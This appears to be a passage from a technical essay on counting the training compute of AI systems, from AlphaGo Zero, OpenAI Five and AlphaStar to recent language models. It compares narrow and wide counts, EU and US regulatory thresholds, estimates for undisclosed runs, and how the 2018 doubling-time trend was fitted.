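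The developers performed over twenty successful surgeries during the run, which makes it hard to say which compute belongs to the final model. If they had started afresh after five months, OpenAI's single-model rule would have excluded those months, but the total includes them because the developers used surgery instead. Berner and colleagues therefore advise taking the figure for OpenAI Five "with a large grain of salt".

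To find out how much surgery had saved, they trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, using only the final version of the model and the game. It took 150 ± 5 pfs-days of optimization compute, about a fifth of OpenAI Five's total, and won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. (The main text has Rerun ending in June 2019 and the appendix in July. July fits the stated length of two months.)

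Rerun's settings were stable enough to check the formula by hand. In each step, each of its 512 optimizers processed 120 samples of 16 time steps for five heroes, or 9,600 inputs. At six operations for each of 159 million parameters, that is 9.2 × 10^12 FLOP. The run went on for at least 56,000 iterations:

32 × 56,000 × 512 × 9.2 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or just under 100 pfs-days.

The published figure of 150 petaflop/s-days is one and a half times this estimate. The run may have continued beyond 56,000 iterations, and the network probably applies some of its parameters several times per step, once for each unit on the map, while the estimate counts each parameter only once. Even so, the two figures are close enough to rule out a large error in the published one.

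Which figure to use depends on the question. Rerun's 150 pfs-days measure the compute needed to train such a player once the developers knew how. The 770 pfs-days include much of the compute used to find out how, but not small experiments or failed attempts. Berner and colleagues estimated that restarting training after each of twenty major surgeries would have taken 40 months. Twenty full runs at 150 pfs-days each would have used 3,000 pfs-days, of which only 150 would have counted under the single-model rule.

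Rerun is the better comparison for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's longest run also started from random parameters and ran to the end without changes, after its developers had tuned the search on earlier, smaller runs.

### AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run

There were two AlphaGo Zero training runs. The first took three days and used a smaller network. The second took about 40 days and produced the strongest version, so it is the one to compare with OpenAI Five. Silver and colleagues report most of the figures needed to count its operations: 29 million games of self-play, 1,600 simulations per move, and 3.1 million updates on batches of 2,048 positions.

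The cost of a forward pass follows from the network's design. An initial layer feeds 39 residual blocks, each of which contains two layers of 256 filters. (The paper speaks of 40 blocks because it counts the initial layer as one. Taking 40 literally would add 2.5 per cent.) A filter covers 3 × 3 points and 256 channels, so each layer has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 parameters. The 78 layers in the blocks and the initial layer have 46 million between them, and the network uses each one at all 361 points of the board:

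46.0 × 10^6 × 361 × 2 = 3.32 × 10^10 FLOP per forward pass.

OpenAI Five's network has more than three times as many parameters as AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network, but it uses most of its parameters just once in a forward pass. Each pass therefore takes only about 3.2 × 10^8 FLOP, a hundredth as much as a pass through AlphaGo Zero's network.

The one missing input is the average length of a game. Assuming 200 moves, self-play took

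29 × 10^6 × 200 × 1,600 × 3.32 × 10^10 = 3.08 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,570 pfs-days.

The updates took

3.1 × 10^6 × 2,048 × 3 × 3.32 × 10^10 = 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 7.3 pfs-days.

Self-play therefore accounts for 99.8 per cent of the total compute. Training used each position about 1.1 times on average, so the imbalance between self-play and training comes almost entirely from the search.

The small figure for updates, 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP, is plausible given the hardware. The developers ran the updates on 64 GPUs over 40 days, so each GPU would have performed 2.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 30 per cent of the average 32-bit peak that Epoch AI gives for hardware of that period.

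The self-play figure is less certain and depends most on game length. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, a blog post that estimates the price of the three-day run, assumes 211 moves, which would raise the figure for the 40-day run to 3,770 pfs-days. Berner and colleagues cite 150 moves as typical for Go, which would lower it to 2,680. Training games could be shorter than usual because the program resigned when it was clearly losing. It played a tenth of the games to the end as a check.

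Two features of the search may lower the count further. After each move, the program kept the still-relevant part of the search tree, so the next search began with some positions already evaluated. If the 1,600 simulations include those carried over, fewer of them needed a new forward pass. The 40-day run also used a table to recognize positions it had already reached by a different order of moves.

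AlphaGo Zero's test matches, by contrast, add to the total. After every 1,000 updates, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far to decide which should generate the next training games. Over 3.1 million updates, that makes 1.24 million test games, about 4 per cent on top of the 29 million training games.

The AlphaGo Zero paper also describes a smaller, three-day run, and it is easy to take inputs from the wrong one. The three-day run consisted of 4.9 million games with a network about half as deep, which comes to only 290 pfs-days for self-play and 0.8 for updates. Using its inputs would make the estimate for AlphaGo Zero twelve times too low.

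### Why OpenAI's value is lower

OpenAI plotted AlphaGo Zero on its chart but didn't include it among its worked examples. An iTnews report from the time, *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*, puts the value at around 1,800 pfs-days. That is about 250 times the compute used for updates, so OpenAI must have included self-play.

OpenAI's figure is also almost exactly half of 3,570. The simplest explanation is that someone counted each multiply-add as one operation, but this is only an inference from the numbers, and it would mean that OpenAI had broken its own counting rule. Shorter games and savings in the search could together explain the gap instead. OpenAI may also have used the hardware method with information from DeepMind, since it confirmed most of its estimates with the systems' developers. In any case, a factor of 2 is within the accuracy OpenAI claimed.

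Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, report Alex Lyzhov's calculation that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Since GPT-3 took 3,640 pfs-days, this implies about 2,400 for AlphaGo Zero. Using OpenAI's figure of 1,800 for AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 took twice as much compute, while using 3,570, the two took about the same amount. The choice of figure affects any growth trend fitted through these years.

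### OpenAI Five on the wide count

Berner and colleagues wrote that they used the method of OpenAI's 2018 analysis to make comparisons easier. However, the 2018 chart's figure of 1,800 pfs-days for AlphaGo Zero must include self-play, while the 770 pfs-days for OpenAI Five do not, so the two figures measure different quantities.

To put OpenAI Five on the wide count, one has to add the forward passes that chose its actions. Its developers aimed to use each sample about once, because they had found in small experiments that reusing data even two or three times could halve the speed of learning. With k = 1 and r = 1, the formula gives

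770 × (1 + 1/3) = about 1,030 pfs-days.

In practice the reuse varied between 0.8 and 2.7. The total would be 1,090 if it had stayed at 0.8 throughout, or 870 if it had stayed at 2.7. OpenAI Five also played a fifth of its games against its own older versions. If training ignored the older versions' moves, the forward passes behind those moves produced no examples, and the total rises by about 30.

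The amount of play gives an independent check on the 260 pfs-days that the formula adds. According to OpenAI, the system had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 by April 2019, including 10,000 by August 2018, before the LSTM doubled in size. At 7.5 actions per second, ten heroes and two operations per parameter, the forward passes come to about 325 pfs-days, or half that if OpenAI counted the two teams' experience separately. The formula's figure lies between these two values.

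The way a training budget is divided is a poor guide to how the compute is divided. The GPUs that chose the actions cost about as much as the optimizers, but by this estimate they performed only a third as many operations. They probably ran less efficiently because they had to process small batches of requests quickly to keep the games running.

On the narrow count, OpenAI Five is about 105 times as large as AlphaGo Zero (770 pfs-days against 7.3), and no plausible error could reverse that ranking. On the wide count, AlphaGo Zero is about 3.5 times as large as OpenAI Five (3,570 against 1,030). This second ranking is much less secure, because the ratio falls to 1.7 with OpenAI's figure of 1,800 for AlphaGo Zero. It is firmer if Rerun replaces OpenAI Five. Rerun used 150 pfs-days for updates and about 50 for rollouts, so it is about 20 times as large as AlphaGo Zero on the narrow count, but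 AlphaGo Zero is about 18 times as large as Rerun on the wide count.

### AlphaZero counted two ways

For AlphaZero, the paper contains enough to count both the games and the hardware. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, with 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions each time. The Go run consisted of 21 million games and took 34 hours. Assuming the same network as in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, a forward pass takes 1.62 × 10^10 FLOP. With 200 moves per game, self-play comes to

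21 × 10^6 × 200 × 800 × 1.62 × 10^10 = 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 630 pfs-days.

The updates add 1.6 pfs-days.

For the hardware method, there is no need to guess a utilization, because the paper reports how fast the search ran. The 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's own AI chips) that generated the games took 200 milliseconds for the 800 simulations behind each Go move, which is 4,000 positions per second. This must be the speed of a single TPU, since a machine with four of them evaluated 16,000 Go positions per second in matches. The figures for chess and shogi show the same ratio of four to one. The 5,000 TPUs could therefore evaluate

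5,000 × 34 × 3,600 × 4,000 = 2.4 × 10^12 positions,

which takes 4.0 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 460 pfs-days.

The two results differ by a factor of 1.4, most likely because of the assumed game length. At 200 milliseconds per move, 5,000 TPUs could play 21 million games in 34 hours only if the games averaged no more than 146 moves. That is close to the 150 that Berner and colleagues cite. The same calculation for chess gives 92 moves, compared with a typical length of 80. The hardware figure of 460 pfs-days is therefore probably better, though the true value may be somewhat lower because the figure assumes that the TPUs were always busy.

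If AlphaGo Zero's games were also about 146 moves long, its 40-day run took 2,600 pfs-days instead of 3,570. This correction wouldn't change its place in the ranking.

The speed per TPU also affects the hardware estimate in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*. The post estimates that DeepMind needed 6,380 TPUs (1,595 machines with four each) for the three-day run, at a cost of almost $3 million. It assumes that a four-TPU machine took 0.4 seconds to run 1,600 simulations. That is 4,000 simulations per second, the speed AlphaZero reached on one TPU. If AlphaGo Zero's training games also ran on single TPUs, the post's chip count and cost are both four times too high.

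The chess and shogi runs used less compute than the Go run, mainly because their boards are smaller. A chessboard has 64 squares where a Go board has 361 points, so a forward pass takes less than a fifth of the operations. By the hardware method, chess took about 110 pfs-days and shogi about 95. The three runs total about 660 pfs-days, but no single network learned all three games, so the total applies to the project rather than to any one model. All these figures are for the 2017 preprint. The 2018 version in *Science* describes a longer Go run, so its numbers shouldn't be mixed with these.

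Databases can also mix the two counts. Epoch AI lists AlphaZero at 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1.3 pfs-days, on 5,064 chips. This is close to the narrow count for Go. Yet Epoch AI also describes AlphaGo Zero as one of the first two models above 10^23 FLOP, a level it reaches only if self-play is included. A reader comparing these values directly would conclude that AlphaZero used about a thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute or less. Counted the same way, AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run was about six times as large as AlphaZero's Go run.

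The entry's total of 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP is too low because it leaves out the compute its chips used to generate games. Spread over 5,064 chips and 34 hours, that total works out to less than 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s per chip. The TPUs ran at more than 300 times that rate when they evaluated Go positions.

### AlphaStar

AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, came out in the same year as OpenAI Five. Instead of playing only against versions of itself, each agent trained within a league of other agents, some of which existed to find weaknesses in the rest. DeepMind trained 12 agents, each on "32 third-generation tensor processing units (TPUs) over 44 days". Lyzhov's estimate uses the hardware method with 33 per cent utilization:

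12 × 44 × 86,400 × 32 × 4.2 × 10^14 × 0.33 = 2.02 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2,340 pfs-days.

The 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s is the peak speed of a board with four chips. If DeepMind meant 32 single chips, the result is four times lower, at 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP or 590 pfs-days. AlphaStar used over twice as much compute as OpenAI Five on the wide count if DeepMind meant boards, but little more than half as much if it meant chips.

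An earlier estimate, made by multiplying 600 agents by 14 days and 16 TPUs following DeepMind's first announcement, was higher still, at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. But the 14 days was how long the whole league ran, and new agents branched off from existing ones during that time, so most of the 600 can't have trained for the full period.

The hardware figures for AlphaStar don't separate updates from rollouts, so we can't count the compute used for updates alone. Counting the whole league seems right, since each agent needed the others as opponents. A single agent's share would be a twelfth of the total.

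### The figures side by side

All figures are in pfs-days. Those without a ± sign are estimates from published inputs.

| System | Narrow count | Wide count | Source of the inputs | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 7.3 | 3,570 | Silver and colleagues | Game length: 2,600 at 146 moves, 3,770 at 211; savings in the search could lower it further |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 0.8 | 290 | Silver and colleagues | The same |
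| AlphaZero, Go (2017) | 1.6 | 460 | Silver and colleagues | 630 if games averaged 200 moves |
| OpenAI Five, at the April 2019 match | 770 ± 50 | 1,030 | Berner and colleagues | Reuse of samples (870 to 1,090); surgery blurs the start of the run |
| Rerun | 150 ± 5 | 200 | Berner and colleagues | Small; builds on lessons from OpenAI Five |
| AlphaStar, whole league | – | 590 or 2,340 | DeepMind's hardware description | Chips or boards; assumed utilization |

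A fair comparison uses the wide count for every system and covers one training run each, from random parameters to the finished model. If a run involved surgery, the compute for a clean rerun should be listed beside it. Narrow counts are also worth reporting, but only next to other narrow counts. If a source gives a single number without explaining it, a rough calculation of the compute for updates alone will usually show which count it is, at least for systems that search. A difference of less than a factor of 2 or 3 doesn't establish which system used more compute, unless both figures come from detailed records like those for Rerun.

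## Deciding what to count for today's largest models

Language models now pose the same counting problem as AlphaGo Zero. When pretraining took nearly all of a model's compute, it hardly mattered what else a total included. Since then, developers have added large amounts of reinforcement learning and trained more on text generated by other models. They also use several times as much compute for experiments as for final runs, so the choice of what to include can change a total by a factor of ten.

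### From pretraining to experiments

Every count includes pretraining, which is usually the largest item. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example answers, adds little. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, a 2024 Meta model, took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1 per cent of its pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning can add much more. The same researchers estimate that all training after pretraining took about 20 per cent of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

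Epoch AI's totals cover a model's pretraining and post-training. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) has more detailed rules, which developers use to check whether a model passes the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act. In general, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

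In a study for the Commission's research service, Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, under which computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts meet the second condition because the current model generates them and they are used mainly to train it. The Commission's annex doesn't name rollouts, but its general rule clearly covers them.

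The two approaches differ on synthetic data, or model-generated training text. Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to generate it if other models could train on the same text, just as nobody counts the effort of writing an ordinary dataset. The Commission includes that compute unless the data are publicly accessible, and it also counts the compute for samples the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100.

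Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating one trillion tokens of synthetic text with a model of the same size takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2 per cent of the pretraining compute. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, a trillion usable tokens take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 22 per cent. Under the Commission's rule, the developer could exclude this compute from the total by publishing the synthetic data.

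In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The Commission leaves out the compute that trained the teacher, though the teacher's forward passes count if they produce private training data. The count for a student could therefore be 10^24 FLOP even if much of its ability came from a teacher that took 10^26 FLOP to train. But if the teacher's training were included, a developer that distilled ten students from one teacher would count the same run ten times.

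Neither approach counts experiments or failed runs if all that survives is what the researchers learned. But if a developer starts a new run from the parameters of an abandoned one, the Commission's rule requires them to include the earlier compute, so all of OpenAI Five's training before each surgery would count. If a developer combines ten finished models that took 10^25 FLOP each into a mixture-of-experts model, the Commission's rule gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's 10^25 FLOP, because they doubt that the combination gains much in capability.

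| Item | Epoch AI | European Commission | Possible effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes | Usually the largest item |
| Reinforcement learning updates | Yes | Yes | Negligible to a large share |
| Rollouts | Usually; AlphaZero's entry omits them | Yes, by the general rule | A third of the updates if training uses every token once; more if the developer discards some |
| Synthetic data | No | Yes, unless public | 2 to 22% in the example above |
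| Training the teacher model | No | No | Can be many times the student's own total |
| Failed runs | No | Only if the parameters survive | Up to a full run each |
| Experiments | No | No | With failed runs and other research, 3 to 9 times the final runs, in money |

### When rollouts outweigh training

Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters, and training on it takes about 6N. If a developer generates G tokens and trains once on a share s of them, reinforcement learning takes

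2NG + 6NsG = 2NG × (1 + 3s).

Rollouts therefore account for 1 / (1 + 3s) of the compute. That is a quarter if the developer trains on every token, half if it trains on a third of them, and 77 per cent if it trains on a tenth. This is the formula for games from the previous section with k = 1/s.

Developers have good reasons to discard rollouts. Many methods have the model attempt each problem several times and then reinforce the attempts that did better than the others. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is no difference to reinforce, so the developer may drop the whole group.

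Suppose the model with 100 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at each of 25 million problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. That makes 4 trillion tokens, of which the developer trains on a quarter:

rollouts: 2 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

updates: 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Including pretraining, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, or 120,000 pfs-days. Without the rollouts, it is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between the two, so this model's legal status would depend on whether its developer counted rollouts.

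Chips also run less efficiently when they generate text. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilization of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, though their appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent for the latter. At utilizations of 25 and 10 per cent, reinforcement learning would take up 28 per cent of the chip time in the example but only 13 per cent of the operations. When a company announces that it spent half its compute on reinforcement learning, readers therefore need to know whether it means chip time or operations.

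Beam's total training compute depends heavily on the utilization assumed for reinforcement learning. Pretraining took about 135,000 chip-days, while four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips took 294,000, more than twice as many. If both stages used the same type of chip, the reinforcement learning chips could have performed at most 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP in those four weeks. At 5 to 20 per cent utilization, they would have performed between 2.9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used in pretraining gives a total between 6 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. With the 1 to 10 per cent utilization from Denain and Wu's appendix, the total would stay below 10^25 FLOP. An outsider can't tell from these figures whether Beam is above or below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

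### What the EU, California and New York count

| Law | Threshold | In pfs-days | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | about 116,000 | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | about 1.16 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | about 1.16 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

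Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and could pose a systemic risk. Its developer has to evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. Developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

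The Commission accepts either an operation count or the hardware method, as long as the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent and documents its assumptions. Operations count equally whatever their number format. Recomputed forward passes don't count, so a developer who uses the hardware method needs a utilization figure that excludes them.

A margin of 30 per cent is much tighter than the factor of 2 or 3 that OpenAI aimed for in 2018. The choice of method alone can change an estimate by more than 30 per cent. Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that developers report both results and that regulators use the geometric mean, but the Commission didn't require this.

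The annex probably misstates when the 6ND formula can be used. It allows the formula for models whose number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the context length. The condition should use the layer width instead of the number of parameters, because the share of compute that 6ND omits depends on the context length relative to the width. As written, the condition would allow the formula for a model with a billion parameters even at a context of a billion tokens.

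California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Compute for reinforcement learning would naturally include rollouts, but it is less clear whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts, because the definition doesn't mention synthetic data. Most of the law's duties apply only to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

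New York's RAISE Act has the same compute threshold. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Brookings and Epoch AI differ on whether any model has come close to 10^26 FLOP. Brookings describes that threshold as several orders of magnitude above current models, but Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data to exceed it. Epoch AI estimates that even GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, within a factor of ten of the threshold.

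Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

### Estimating undisclosed runs

Grok 4 is a good test of how well outsiders can estimate training compute, since xAI published neither its size nor its number of training tokens. Epoch AI started from what it knew about the resources behind Grok 3, assumed a factor by which xAI had scaled up training for Grok 4, and estimated that the training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. xAI's cluster in Memphis had reached 100,000 H100s by July 2024, and a cluster of that size would need about 102 days to supply those hours.

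The scale-up factor is the weakest step. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. We can't work out reinforcement learning's share of compute from that ratio alone. If Grok 3's reinforcement learning took 2 per cent as much compute as its pretraining, Grok 4's would have taken 20 per cent as much as Grok 3's pretraining. If it took 10 per cent, Grok 4's reinforcement learning would have matched Grok 3's entire pretraining.

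The next step is to convert hours into operations. At the H100's 16-bit peak, 246 million hours amount to

246 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which implies a utilization of 57 per cent. No run in the earlier sections reached that level at 16-bit precision, and reinforcement learning should have lowered utilization. xAI may have used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the training, since 57 per cent of the 16-bit peak is only about 29 per cent of the 8-bit peak. If it did not, either the hours are too low or the FLOP total is too high. At a more typical 16-bit utilization of 30 to 40 per cent, the same hours give 2.6 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

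Epoch AI warns of "significant uncertainty" in both the hours and the FLOP total, but gives no numerical range for either in its account of the estimate. It does give a range for the price of an H100-hour, $1.90 to $2.20, which leads to a median training cost of $490 million. That range is narrow because it covers only the rental price. If the true number of hours were half as large, the training cost would halve, as would the estimate of 310 GWh of electricity, which Epoch AI also derived from the hours.

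In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, with each range running from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The estimate of the cluster's size is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. Epoch AI used these ranges to estimate the cost of training, but one can also convert them into FLOP by assuming a utilization of 20 to 40 per cent.

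For the central estimate, take the geometric mean of each range:

63,200 × 122 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.283 = 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, or 2.2 million pfs-days.

Multiplying the three low values together, and then the three high ones, would make the range too wide, because all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the usual method is to add the squares of the logarithms of the high-to-low ratios and take the square root. The ratios are 2.5, 1.83 and 2, with natural logarithms of 0.92, 0.61 and 0.69. The result is 1.30, which corresponds to a combined ratio of 3.7. Dividing and multiplying the central estimate by the square root of 3.7 gives a range of 1.0 to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 was probably above California's threshold.

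No closed frontier model from 2026 appears to have a published compute estimate. Epoch AI acknowledges in a note in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. Grok 4's place at the top of Epoch AI's list therefore isn't evidence that training runs have stopped growing.

Without details of a run, we can only estimate what a company could have trained. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A quarter of that capacity at 30 per cent utilization could perform 10^27 FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4, in about 90 days. The uncertainty in capacity alone widens that to between 71 and 125 days. Such a run was therefore possible, but OpenAI also needed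 its chips to serve users and run experiments.

### The final run as a share of research spending

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

The $5 billion figure rests partly on an assumption. Press reports based on investor documents from September 2024 gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, the latter spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two and doubled the $1 billion. Without the doubling, the share of final runs rises from about 10 to about 12 per cent. The documents also included projections for the last months of the year.

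The estimate for the final runs depends mostly on GPT-4.5. At the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, training it took 185 million H100-hours at $2.12 each, or about $390 million. For OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, Epoch AI could only assume that the extra training used between 1 and 30 per cent as much compute as training the models they were built on.

As at OpenAI, final training runs seem to account for a minority of research compute spending at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both disclosed that spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs made up 22.6 per cent of it at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on one video model, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, its share falls to about 12 per cent.

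These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If OpenAI's final runs had a utilization of 30 per cent and everything else had 15 per cent, a tenth of the spending would have bought 18 per cent of the operations. A training run with a lot of reinforcement learning would narrow the difference in utilization.

The cost of a single run is therefore a poor estimate of a research budget. Judging by these three companies, total spending on research compute is 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs. If xAI had OpenAI's ratio, a $490 million run for Grok 4 would imply about $5 billion in research compute, but nobody outside xAI knows its actual ratio. Serving users is a separate expense, on which OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2025, it split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users.

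The ratio also can't be used to convert one model's compute into a company's annual total, because a year's budget may cover several released models, and a model's experiments may fall in the year before its release.

### A template for reporting

Erben and colleagues suggest that developers keep records of the cluster used in each phase, its utilization, the length of training, the model's architecture and the assumptions behind the estimate. A published figure can include much less detail. The template below uses the GPT-4.5 estimate as an example.

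| Field | What to state | Example: GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training stages included; treatment of rollouts, synthetic data, teacher models and repeated work | Final training run, with any rollouts made on the same cluster during that time; no experiments |
| Method | Operation count, hardware method or both | Hardware method |
| Inputs | Each number, and whether it is published, estimated or assumed | 40,000–100,000 H100s and 90–165 days (Epoch AI's estimates); 20–40% utilization (assumed) |
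| Precision | Number format and matching peak speed; whether a multiply-add counts as two operations | 16-bit (assumed), dense peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s; two operations |
| Range | Central value, interval and the probability it covers | 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 2 million pfs-days; 80% range of 1 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP |

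## Fitting the growth trend and testing it

In 2018, OpenAI fitted a growth rate to compute estimates and found a doubling every 3.4 months. That rate describes the years it covered fairly well, but growth in the largest training runs slowed soon afterwards. Since 2020, the compute used to train the largest language models has doubled about every five months.

### From a list of systems to a doubling time

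Fitting the trend starts with a written rule for choosing systems, so that anyone applying it would get the same list. The next step is to take the logarithm of each system's training compute and fit a straight line against publication date. On a logarithmic scale, growth by a constant factor each year is a straight line, and an estimate that is double the true value counts as much as one that is half of it.

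If x is the date in years, y the base-10 logarithm of compute, and x̄ and ȳ their averages, the least-squares slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)².

Compute then grows by a factor of 10^b a year, and

doubling time in months = 12 / log2(yearly growth) = 3.61 / b.

A slope of 0.7, for example, means fivefold growth a year and a doubling time of 5.2 months.

The slope also needs a confidence interval, which Sevilla and colleagues calculate with a method called the bootstrap. They draw systems at random from their list, allowing repeats, until they have a new list of the same length. They multiply each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 to allow for errors in the estimates, then fit a line. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95 per cent of the resulting slopes as the interval. It covers the scatter of systems around a steady trend, but not the chance that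 the trend changes the following year.

### Reconstructing the 2018 result

OpenAI chose systems that were "relatively well known", used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough information available to estimate that compute. Sevilla and colleagues count 15 of them in the fit.

Two of the 15 data points are enough to get close to the published doubling time. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, used roughly 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which appeared about 61 months earlier, in September 2012. That is log2(300,000) = 18.2 doublings, or one every 3.35 months.

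OpenAI fitted a line through the whole sample and gave the doubling time on its chart as 3.43 months. In the text, OpenAI first wrote 3.5 months, then later changed it to 3.4, the closer rounding. AI Impacts, a research site on AI forecasting, has preserved the original wording. The small difference compounds, so over five years a 3.4-month doubling time gives 1.4 times as much growth as a 3.5-month one.

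Readers can reproduce most of the fit using the values OpenAI published for eleven of the systems and the 1,800 pfs-days reported at the time for a twelfth, AlphaGo Zero.

| System | Date | pfs-days |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 2012.42 | 0.0021 |
| AlexNet | 2012.75 | 0.0058 |
| Visualizing CNNs | 2013.87 | 0.0062 |
| DQN | 2013.97 | 0.000027 |
| VGG | 2014.68 | 0.098 |
| Seq2Seq | 2014.69 | 0.085 |
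| DeepSpeech 2 | 2015.94 | 0.30 |
| ResNet | 2015.94 | 0.117 |
| Neural Machine Translation | 2016.74 | 79 |
| Xception | 2016.77 | 5.0 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 2016.85 | 22 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017.80 | 1,800 |

The slope is 1.10, which means compute grew by a factor of 12.5 a year and doubled every 3.3 months. The table below shows how that result changes with the choice of systems. The intervals come from the standard regression formula.

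| Systems in the fit | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 3.3 | 2.4–5.5 |
| Without DQN | 3.7 | 2.8–5.3 |
| Without AlphaGo Zero | 3.7 | 2.5–7.4 |
| Without either | 4.2 | 3.1–6.5 |
| All twelve, with only the updates counted for AlphaGo Zero (7.3 pfs-days) | 4.0 | 2.7–7.3 |
| All twelve plus the first Transformer | 3.8 | 2.6–7.7 |

OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months is well within the range of these estimates, but OpenAI published no uncertainty interval, and the data would have supported anything from about two and a half months to more than five. The last row covers the first Transformer, published in June 2017, which OpenAI deliberately left out. Training it took only 0.089 pfs-days, so OpenAI listed it separately among results that used modest compute. Leaving it out is consistent with the selection rule. The fitted line describes the largest runs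 and is a poor guide to how much compute an important result needed.

The close match between the two-system calculation and the full fit is partly luck. AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero both lie about 12 or 13 times above the line through all twelve systems, so the two deviations cancel.

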